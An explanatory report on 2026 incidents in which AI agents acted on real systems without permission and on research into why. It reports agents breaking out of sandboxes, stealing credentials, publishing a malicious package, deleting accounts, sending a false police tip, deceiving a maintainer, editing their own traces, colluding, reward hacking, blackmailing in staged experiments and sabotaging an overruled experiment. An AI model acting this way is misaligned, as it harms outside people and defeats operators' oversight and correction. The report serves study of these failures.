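Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on July 29 to answer seven questions about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. It also set the period to be investigated, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the events in May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. The agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether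 the safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or whether OpenAI had handled it well. The outside investigators therefore had no mandate to ask why staff let the test continue on June 27, which is probably the most important question for preventing another case.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They planned to spend two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice when the first data proved too limited.

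The investigators had unusually good evidence. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them and concluded that the agents in the transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But many transcripts are incomplete, so the investigators believe the transcripts cover only a little over 90% of that activity. They could not question the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

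There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. Wijk and colleagues caught the model making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Some agents had also tampered with parts of their own records, though the cases found were small and obvious. The basic sequence of events is reliable because the transcripts, the message board and Hugging Face's logs support one another, but the counts of motives and hesitations are less reliable.

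### Where the accounts differ

Some of the disagreements are only about what to count. Hugging Face dates the attack from July 9, counting the agents' work from their outside base, while OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems from July 11. OpenAI says the agent that found the user credentials on July 10 had 14 of them, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones.

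The accounts also differ on the agents' goal. Hugging Face and OpenAI emphasise the theft of test solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

OpenAI's account changed the most. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) described a "highly isolated environment" and blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model". A week later, it said the pre-release model was an internal prototype it had never meant to release. In the July 21 statement, OpenAI also said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not mention that the alert came six days after Hugging Face had stopped the attack, or that agents had been getting around the isolation since May. The August report includes these facts, many of them embarrassing to the company, which is a reason to take it more seriously than the first statement.

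### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the package server from its research sandboxes and reduced their access to outside networks. It now requires high-risk model code to run in more strongly isolated virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls. JFrog has been fixing the flaws in its software, and Willison (2026) counts eight in the release notes that JFrog credits to OpenAI.

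OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has access to tools during reinforcement learning or testing. Severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a system to end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert. In training, it is expanding the rewards for stopping safely when a task is impossible, and teaching models to distrust instructions from unauthorized sources.

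OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and harness of the commercial ChatGPT. Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI produced them itself after the incident, and it had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring. The 30-minute rule may matter more than the better monitors, because the alert on June 27 worked but the people who received it let the test continue.

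ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, urged OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence.

On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, on its latest models intended for release. On August 26, some research was slowly resuming, but the largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while the company gathered evidence from smaller ones. Fortune (2026) reports that by early September OpenAI had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. Astra belongs to the same family as the model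 whose agents took over OpenAI's research cluster on July 19, though OpenAI says the two had different final training.

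## Other cases of agents acting on real systems without permission

OpenAI's announcement on July 21 led Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. On July 23, staff began searching the records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet, and they halted all such tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that by the next day they had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the break-in.

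In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to study, staff found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the earlier search had missed. It was in a further batch of transcripts in which Claude had had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including those from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

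### Four exercises with an open internet connection

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open, so unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude did not have to break out of its environment. The instructions also did not specify which systems were in scope. The models ran without the cyber safeguards used in Anthropic's commercial products, and each agent worked alone for between 10 and 34 hours.

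The January case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent accidentally cut off its own target, which made the exercise impossible. It tried to quit, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the quit command from working, and it tried to give up seven more times. It then reached a machine belonging to an outside party, used a password stored there to gain administrator control, collected more credentials and read one person's private information. It briefly considered that the machine might be unrelated to the exercise, but otherwise treated everything it found as part of it. It stopped only when it ran out of its computing budget.

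Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real. In four runs, it failed to break into the fictional company in the exercise and found a real company with almost the same name. It assumed that the real company had agreed to take part. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded all the users' email addresses, read private data and deleted a user's account, and it continued until it lost access.

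Claude Mythos 5 affected the most systems. To reach its fictional target, it published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site where most Python programmers get their packages. Getting an account there took most of the session, and the agent looked for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that routinely check new packages. One of them leaked credentials, which the agent used to enter the company's live database. Early in the run, the agent had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that the internet it was using was simulated. The session timed out while the agent was preparing another package.

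The only agent to stop on its own ran on an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target had shut down automatically after 24 hours. The agent tested whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly concluded it was a replica, and scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets. It broke into one organisation's systems, which it mistook for another contestant's exercise, downloaded files and installed a script for controlling a machine remotely. It then recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and ended the attack.

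In July, Anthropic saw this as a possible sign that more advanced models behave better. Its later tests make the outcome look more like luck, because when researchers replayed the session from the moment of recognition, the agent backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic has also withdrawn its July judgement that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because it no longer takes the models' statements about being in a simulation as proof of what they believed. The July report did not mention the deleted account.

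Almost everything public about these incidents comes from Anthropic, which has released the Mythos 5 transcript for others to study. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees about confidential matters. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR researchers published separately in October, is much more limited. It is based only on Anthropic's risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions.

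### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a case in one of its own tests while the test was still running. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise that compared two practice networks, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking work. On the morning of July 28, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Within about an hour, staff had ended every run.

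They later found that agents in 10 of the runs had taken 19 actions against real people and organisations, starting on July 25. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

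The agent also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One member of the public grew suspicious and opened the code only inside a protected environment. The agent left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and agents in later runs found and reused the accounts it had set up.

AISI found that no harm resulted, but acknowledges that in several cases only an alert human prevented harm. Scientific American reports that AISI considers this the clearest example it has seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being told to.

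The agents had permission to use the internet, and none escaped a sandbox. Nobody had told them not to deceive people, because AISI had not thought models with alignment training needed that instruction. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe the exercise had no legitimate solution. But agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty instructions cannot fully explain the behavior. AISI does not know exactly when the Mythos 5 agent understood that its targets were real.

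Anthropic says that Claude never tried to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents in the company's own four incidents. In AISI's test, the same model, Mythos 5, altered the traces of its actions and recruited helpers. Anthropic's assessment explicitly excludes the AISI case, so the two accounts do not contradict each other, but Anthropic's statement cannot be extended to Mythos 5 in general.

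### Meta's disclosure

Meta has said much less. On August 5, it disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. According to The News, Meta said a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access, and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in an outside service. The news site The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported, citing unnamed sources, that it had altered the victim's internal systems. *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Meta promised to publish more once it had established the facts.

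Two days later, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, questioning the company's sandboxing, its monitoring and how it decides to relax safeguards for tests. The initial disclosure did not specify how long the intrusion lasted or whether the agent had identified its target as real.

Irregular was involved in this case as well as Anthropic's, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out. Five intrusions by two companies' models therefore trace back to test environments from one supplier. They are weaker evidence of a general pattern than five unconnected cases would be, but they also suggest that one supplier's mistake can expose several AI companies at once.

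### Actions on real websites

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during a test on random web pages, in which nobody had asked it to attack anything. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

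On a page about an unsolved killing, the agent posed as a witness and claimed to have seen "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. The form was open to anyone, so the agent needed no credential and exploited no vulnerability. Inventing evidence for a murder inquiry is destructive on any sensible reading, even if the agent arguably kept to the letter of its instructions.

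The notification to the police went to spam, and nobody acted on the tip. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28, 72 days after the agent sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic's October 9 report also describes Claude models exploiting flaws on outside servers and bypassing restrictions on paid data, in incidents from internal use and tests. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations and plans to keep it off until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

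### Comparing the cases

The table includes the intrusion into Hugging Face. Times run from the start of the activity to its discovery unless otherwise noted.

| Case | Was isolation broken or missing? | One agent or many? | Who noticed? | How long did it take? | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Broken, through software flaws | About 700 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Four days until Hugging Face locked them out, 11 until OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | Control of servers, stolen credentials and code, access to five datasets |
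| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Missing | One | Anthropic, after its first search had missed it | About seven months | Control of one outside machine, one person's data read |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Missing | One in each of four runs | Anthropic | At most about three months | User data copied, an account deleted |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Missing | One | PyPI removed the package, Anthropic found the intrusion | An hour for the package, at most about three months for the intrusion | 15 systems ran malicious code, one company's database entered |
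| Anthropic's internal research model | Missing | One | Anthropic, after the agent had stopped | At most about three months | Files taken, remote-control script installed |
| AISI's test | Neither, AISI allowed internet access | Mostly one, with later agents reusing its accounts | AISI, and a maintainer who rejected the code | Three days, then an hour to contain | None found |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Missing | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | One company compromised, its systems reportedly altered |
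| False police tip | Neither, the task used live websites | One | Anthropic | 72 days | False entry in police records |

Only OpenAI's agents had to get past a barrier to reach the internet. The Claude intrusions began with a connection that should not have existed, so better sandboxes would have prevented them. They would not have helped AISI or the Philadelphia police, because the people running those tests had chosen to leave the internet open. Those tests needed narrower limits on what the agents could reach.

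Detection appears to be weaker than containment. Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have discovered an intrusion into its own systems. The organisations whose systems Claude entered learned of it from Anthropic, in one case about seven months later. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that companies quickly locked down their test environments after the summer, but that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with the models' capabilities. The delays in the table support this, although the companies have since changed their monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that now blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test environment before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a human. AISI is also adding live monitoring and now requires staff to justify internet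 access for each test.

All eight cases are deviations, the lowest of the three degrees of loss of control on the scale that Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research proposed. Bounded loss of control, the next degree, starts at $1.4 billion of damage. Nobody has published a cost for any of these cases, but the known harm consists of a few compromised systems, some copied data and a good deal of work for security staff. Even if the Hugging Face intrusion had cost $100 million, which nothing in the public record suggests, it would score 54 on the logarithmic scale, below the boundary of 62. The Meta case is the least certain to classify because the company has disclosed so little, but damage of more than $1 billion would be difficult to hide.

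The scale also measures how hard it is to stop the AI system and halt the damage already under way. The Hugging Face case is the strongest candidate for a higher placing on this measure, because the agents went on attacking OpenAI's network for six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. However, OpenAI's staff could end the runs as soon as they understood what was happening. AISI could do the same, and needed about an hour. Apollo uses "persistence" to mean resistance to being stopped, which does not cover agents that keep running because nobody is looking.

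The Opus 4.6 case is hard to classify under that distinction. The agent worked for hours, not months, but it left a stranger's machine with settings that made it easier to break into, and the owner did not know. That exposure could have kept causing damage without any further action by the agent. However, once Anthropic told the owner, the repair was ordinary security work, so "deviation" still fits.

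These incidents place low on Apollo's scale because it measures the damage the agents did rather than what they attempted. The malicious package reached security companies' scanners, which are built to handle malicious software, and AISI's agent encountered a careful maintainer. The same actions could have done far more damage to less prepared targets, but the scale doesn't account for that possibility.

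### What the incident counts measure

The number of such cases depends on what is counted. Anthropic reported four incidents, which took place in seven runs. Together with Meta's, they can be counted as five intrusions, two companies or one supplier. AISI's case can be counted as one incident, 10 runs or 19 actions, and the Hugging Face intrusion as one incident or about 17,600 recorded actions.

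The best-known running total is the Loss of Control Observatory's count of user reports on X. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, runs the Observatory and began monitoring in November, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reports 306 incidents in July 2026, 158 in June and 1,664 in the year so far.

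Comparing July with June alone exaggerates the trend. The yearly total includes 1,200 incidents outside those two months. If they all occurred between January and May, those months averaged 240 each, so June was unusually quiet and July was about a quarter above the earlier average, not double it. If the total goes back to November, the earlier average drops to about 171 and July stands out more. July had the highest figure in either case.

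Even if the rise in posts is real, it could come from agents behaving worse, more people using them, or more attention to incidents. More attention could well explain the rise in July, because Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic all disclosed intrusions in the second half of that month.

Daily figures would help separate these explanations. If the increase was already under way in early July, news of the Hugging Face intrusion cannot have started it. Dividing the number of incidents by the number of tasks agents carried out would show whether the risk per task had risen, but only the companies know how many tasks there were. Knowing how many of the posts described events from earlier months would also help.

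Counting posts also misses some of the most serious cases, because users can post only about what they notice. For months, nobody inside or outside Anthropic noticed the Claude intrusions. The same is true of the police tip. An agent that ignores an instruction in front of its user is far more likely to be counted than one that quietly copies a stranger's database. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the Observatory wants AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents themselves. That would fill part of this gap.

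The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had 30 cases by October 2026, about a tenth of what the Observatory recorded in July alone. The database must either use a much stricter test for inclusion or receive reports of far fewer events. A short list of well-documented cases is more useful for studying how agents go wrong, because someone can check each entry, but it is little help in estimating how often they do. A large stream of posts might show a change early, provided someone then finds out what caused it.

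Company records can be used to calculate how often agents act without permission, but the resulting rates don't apply to everyday use. In Anthropic's first search, Claude broke into real systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's test, agents exceeded their permissions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. Much of the difference comes from the conditions of the runs. Anthropic's figure covers every run in which Claude might have had internet access, while AISI's agents all had it and were given a very hard task. AISI's runs were also not independent, because later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

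The companies have flagged more suspicious events than they have described in detail. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report of September 26 that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of security incidents. These still had to be checked, and the number could shrink greatly. Anthropic's filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts in its own search, and the review left four serious incidents. The October report added less serious ones, which a search for major intrusions could miss.

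## Why agents overstep

The Claude agent that published a malicious package and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did similar things, but not necessarily for the same reason. There are four main explanations for why agents exceed their permissions: they pursue the task regardless of the consequences, hold mistaken or convenient beliefs about their situation, seek survival and power as a means to other ends, or imitate stories about rogue AI. More than one explanation can apply to the same agent. A good way to tell them apart is to ask what would have made the agent stop.

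### Pursuing the task at any cost

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes whatever led to a high score more likely. If the grader checks only the final answer, a model that copies the answer scores as well as one that works it out. Getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. In an old example given by OpenAI, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to keep hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

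If this is why agents overstep, we would expect them to do it mostly when they can't complete a task honestly, and to stop when they have an acceptable way to give up. We would also expect them to overstep more when training rewards it more.

The Hugging Face case closely fits the first part of this. Almost all the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Each of these unsolved tasks was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a task that some model had solved. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that agents were more likely to join the board when the company allowed them more reasoning, although an agent that runs for longer also has more time to find the board by chance.

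OpenAI then reviewed its training records and found that graders had rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the testing tool, obtained the original, copied it and received a high score. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a practice social media site that had no function for setting the time. The agent took full control of its machine to change the time, and the grader rewarded that too. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model behind most of the attack.

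OpenAI plausibly concludes that such rewards can reinforce the behaviour, but a rise during training does not prove that this reinforcement caused the events in July. OpenAI had also tuned its search to find the kinds of misbehaviour it already knew about. But the cheating also occurred outside hacking tests. Fortune (2026) reports that METR found GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat too often for METR to assess its abilities with confidence.

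An experiment at Anthropic suggests that training on tasks where cheating is possible can lead agents to overstep. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a Claude model on 80 sets of tasks known to allow cheating, then put it into simulations of that summer's incidents. The model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies to get an answer key. In one simulation it did so after describing its target as real. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face case, Anthropic found that the model trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never attacked.

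The comparison with the starting version does not fully separate the effect of learning to cheat from the effect of more reinforcement learning. But the ordinary Claude models had also had extensive reinforcement learning, and they did not attack. This is the best evidence so far that reward hacking in training can lead to intrusions, though it comes from simulations with deliberately easy targets.

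However, agents are sometimes willing to stop, so "at any cost" is an overstatement. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that got into a stranger's machine had first tried to quit, but a faulty command kept it from doing so. Anthropic also replayed the session in which its internal research model's target had shut down, this time with an instruction that let the agent end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every replay, the agent gave up within four turns of discovering that the target was gone, where a turn is one round of reasoning and action.

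The instructions and the harness matter too. In preliminary experiments with a commercial product's setup, OpenAI saw attacks drop more than a hundredfold. That would be surprising if the model had a fixed drive to break into things. OpenAI changed the harness and the instructions together, so the result doesn't show which made the difference.

Reward hacking does not explain one part of the Hugging Face case well. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, though they had no time to check the results in detail. As expected from reward hacking, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it. But 21 wanted to help other agents, and some agents ruined their own runs in experiments that could only benefit the others. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run for such an experiment. After others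 pressed it, it concluded "Sacrifice rational" because its own chances were probably already near zero.

An agent pursuing only a higher score for itself would have had little reason to do this. According to OpenAI, the agents adopted one another's goals, and their habit of collaborating carried over from training in which working with other agents was allowed and useful. So an agent may exceed its permissions to pursue a task its operator didn't give it.

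### Mistaken or convenient beliefs

An agent may also overstep because it has the facts wrong. Anthropic first gave this explanation for its own incidents, but withdrew it after its researchers tested whether Claude's stated belief that the internet was a simulation behaved like an honest mistake.

When the evidence changes, someone with a convenient belief explains it away, or accepts it and carries on, whereas someone who is simply mistaken changes course. Anthropic calls interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action *biased reasoning*, and continuing a task even when this could lead to harm *recklessness*.

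The researchers focused on Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious package. They showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output the agent had received from a computer during the run, on its own, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the run, the agent had clearly recognised evidence as real only three times, in 1% of its actions. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions and ignored whether it was real in the rest.

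That gap probably exaggerates the bias, because the copies were answering a direct question while the agent was only commenting as it worked. Anthropic had also told the agent that it had no internet access, which gave it some reason to distrust a web page that looked real.

The resampling experiments avoid this problem because they change the evidence and keep the rest of the history the same:

1. The researchers cut the transcript off at a chosen point, for example just before the agent committed itself to publishing the package.
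2. They edit the most recent output to make it look more clearly real or more clearly fake, or leave it alone for comparison.
3. They let Mythos 5 continue from there for five turns, many times over, while another Claude model imitates the replies of the computers.
4. An AI grader counts how often the agent still takes the harmful step.

Just before committing to its plan, the agent noted that the target might be real in about 11% of runs, and in about 88% when the signs that it was real were stronger. It went ahead in about 45% of runs either way. This is evidence against an honest mistake, because correcting the agent's belief should have changed what it did.

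When the researchers added a line stating that the machine was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it. Reminders to stay within scope also worked, but only briefly. The agent stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time when the reminder was three turns old.

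The researchers also interrupted the recorded run at many points to ask the agent whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it settled on its plan, it said they might in as many as 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never said so, although the evidence that the internet was real had only grown. Its plan seems to have influenced what it believed about the internet.

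The other Claude agents went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 already knew that its target was a real company, so further proof made no difference. In replays, it acted against the company about two-thirds of the time either way. A notice that access was forbidden cut this to 23%, and a direct message from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 does seem to have been mistaken about whether it had permission, but it hardly considered the question, raising authorisation in only 1.5% of the replays.

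The agents' beliefs about their task explain much less about the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues checked at most 30 transcripts for agents that concluded the attack was part of their task, and found none. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Anthropic built a simulated exercise to find out whether its incidents were flukes. The only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and Anthropic counted how often a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person, planting malicious software or breaking into someone else's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did so in only 21% and 22% of runs, so the results look more like one unusually bad model than steady progress. Mythos 5 also tried to get out of its sandbox in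 about 60% of runs on tasks such as ordinary software engineering, so the problem was not limited to hacking exercises.

These figures don't estimate what happens in real use, because an automated auditor was steering the scenarios towards misbehaviour. In every run where a model did something severely harmful, it also correctly treated some part of the situation as fake. The simulation therefore can't show whether the models misbehaved because they thought the situation wasn't real, or decided it wasn't real because they wanted to continue.

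Anthropic has not found the root cause. Many of its training tasks take place in simulated environments, which may make its models more likely to assume they are in one when unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour, such as paying with a colleague's credit card, on the grounds that the environment was simulated. But this became rarer as training went on, so training does not seem to have consistently rewarded it.

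When the researchers asked Mythos 5 about possible harm, its answers depended partly on who would supposedly read them. 13% of the answers acknowledged that harm was possible, compared with 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the model's operators would not see. The model's reasoning also led one of Anthropic's automated monitors to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Tools for interpreting the model's internal activity found hints of unstated doubt, but Anthropic considers these inconclusive.

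Chains of thought are still worth reading, and the ones at Hugging Face were openly incriminating. But researchers need to test a model's explanation of its own motive, as in the tests above, by changing the supposed motive and seeing whether the behaviour changes too.

### Survival and power as means to other ends

The oldest of the four explanations predates language models. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, set it out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It is known as instrumental convergence, and it runs roughly as follows:

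1. An agent has a final goal and chooses the actions that it expects to serve that goal best.
2. For almost any final goal, some things help: staying in operation, keeping the goal unchanged, and having more money, computing power and information.
3. A sufficiently capable agent will recognise this.
4. Unless those things are too costly or risky to get, the agent will therefore pursue them, whatever its final goal is.

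The agent that was fixing delivery dates for the online shop could resist being shut down, even without a fear of death, if it worked out that it cannot fix the bug once somebody has switched it off.

The first premise is the most doubtful for today's agents, because a language model may have no goal that outlasts its current task. If its only goal is to finish that task, extra power is useful only as far as the task requires. By this argument, the agent would take passwords and computers when it gets stuck, but have no reason to keep them afterwards. By the same argument, an agent with a lasting goal would also resist shutdown and collect power it has no immediate use for.

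The events of 2026 mostly fit the limited version. Of the 100 agents whose reasons Wijk and colleagues had classified, 66 sought shared infrastructure or credentials in general, usually alongside information about the scorer. OpenAI found that some agents stopped thinking about their own task and gathered whatever access might be useful to the group, which goes a little further than the limited version. But agents also ended their own runs for the sake of experiments. This is consistent with Omohundro and Bostrom's accounts, which treat survival as only a means, but it is hard to reconcile with agents that value survival for itself. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents, and Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation in the model they had trained to cheat.

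The best-known evidence for something stronger comes from experiments that Anthropic published in 2025. In the main scenario, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4 monitors the email of a fictional company called Summit Bridge. It finds that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is about to shut the model down and is having an affair.

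Anthropic ran versions of this scenario on 16 models from several companies, varying whether the model faced replacement and whether the company's plans conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions. Opus 4 blackmailed Johnson in 96% of runs when both were true, while the models almost never blackmailed anyone when neither was. Models from other companies frequently disobeyed explicit instructions not to cause harm, according to The Jerusalem Post.

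In one variation of the experiment, some models still turned to blackmail or leaked secrets after the researchers had told them that their replacement would pursue the same goal. This is hard to explain by instrumental convergence, because an agent that wanted to survive only to achieve its goal should have accepted being replaced.

Critics of these experiments usually object that staged scenarios reveal little about ordinary use. The researchers supplied a threat, a secret and a deadline, and left the model few ways to respond other than blackmail. A blackmail rate of 96% under those conditions shows that a model is willing to blackmail someone in at least one situation, but not how often that situation arises in an office.

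Another worry is that the models behaved this way only because the scenario was obviously a test. Opus 4 blackmailed Johnson in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it stated that it was a test. In 2025 this seemed like good evidence against that explanation. It is less convincing now, because Mythos 5's behavior has shown that a model's statements about what is real can be only loosely connected to what it does.

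In one scenario from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), an AI research agent objects to an experiment that would alter a model's capacity for introspection, and the project leader overrules it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. Ten of the other models did nothing secret in 200 runs. The researchers acknowledge that they looked for failures and adjusted the scenario to bring them out, partly using Gemini 3.1 Pro itself, so the results cannot be used to rank the models or predict their everyday behaviour. Still, Gemini acted on its own objection and against its instructions, which pursuit of the assigned task cannot explain.

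At least one comparable case has occurred outside the laboratory. Lynch and colleagues recount that a volunteer maintainer of the programming library matplotlib rejected an agent's contribution, and the agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The agent used coercion to get its code accepted and showed no sign of caring about its own survival.

### Imitating stories about AI

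In May 2026, Anthropic offered a different explanation for the blackmail, attributing it mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Ars Technica, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*, 2026). *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) presents the technical work behind the claim.

Before any reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of human writing, including stories in which somebody tries to switch off a computer and the computer fights back. The Summit Bridge scenario resembles the opening of such a story, and the model may simply continue it. This would explain why a model might resist being replaced by a successor with the same goal, since a character in a story doesn't need a good instrumental reason to resist. If so, changing a model's training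 text should change its behavior, even if the rewards stay the same.

Training experiments support that last point. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to cheat but did not demonstrate it. Cheating increased or decreased depending on the documents. The researchers present this work as preliminary, and training on a concentrated set of documents about Claude is very different from training on a dataset with a few thousand novels scattered through it.

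A more direct test is to train models from scratch on different text, as Tice, Radmard and colleagues did with fairly small models in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). Adding text about misbehaving AI made the models' answers more misaligned, while adding text about well-behaved AI cut the share of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. This is good evidence that such text matters, though giving misaligned answers to test questions is very different from taking a harmful action such as blackmailing an executive.

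Anthropic says the model "most likely" learned to blackmail from science fiction, but its evidence for this cause is weaker than its evidence for the remedy. Lynch and colleagues note that the company has made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, and The Next Web describes the remedy as teaching the model the reasons for good behaviour as well as the rules. This training could work whatever caused the bad behaviour, so its success doesn't confirm the science fiction explanation.

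Stories in the training data are a poor explanation for the intrusions of 2026. Qi and colleagues trained a model to cheat, and only that model attacked anyone, although the version they started from had been trained on the same stories. The stories may have contributed, but they were not enough without the training to cheat.

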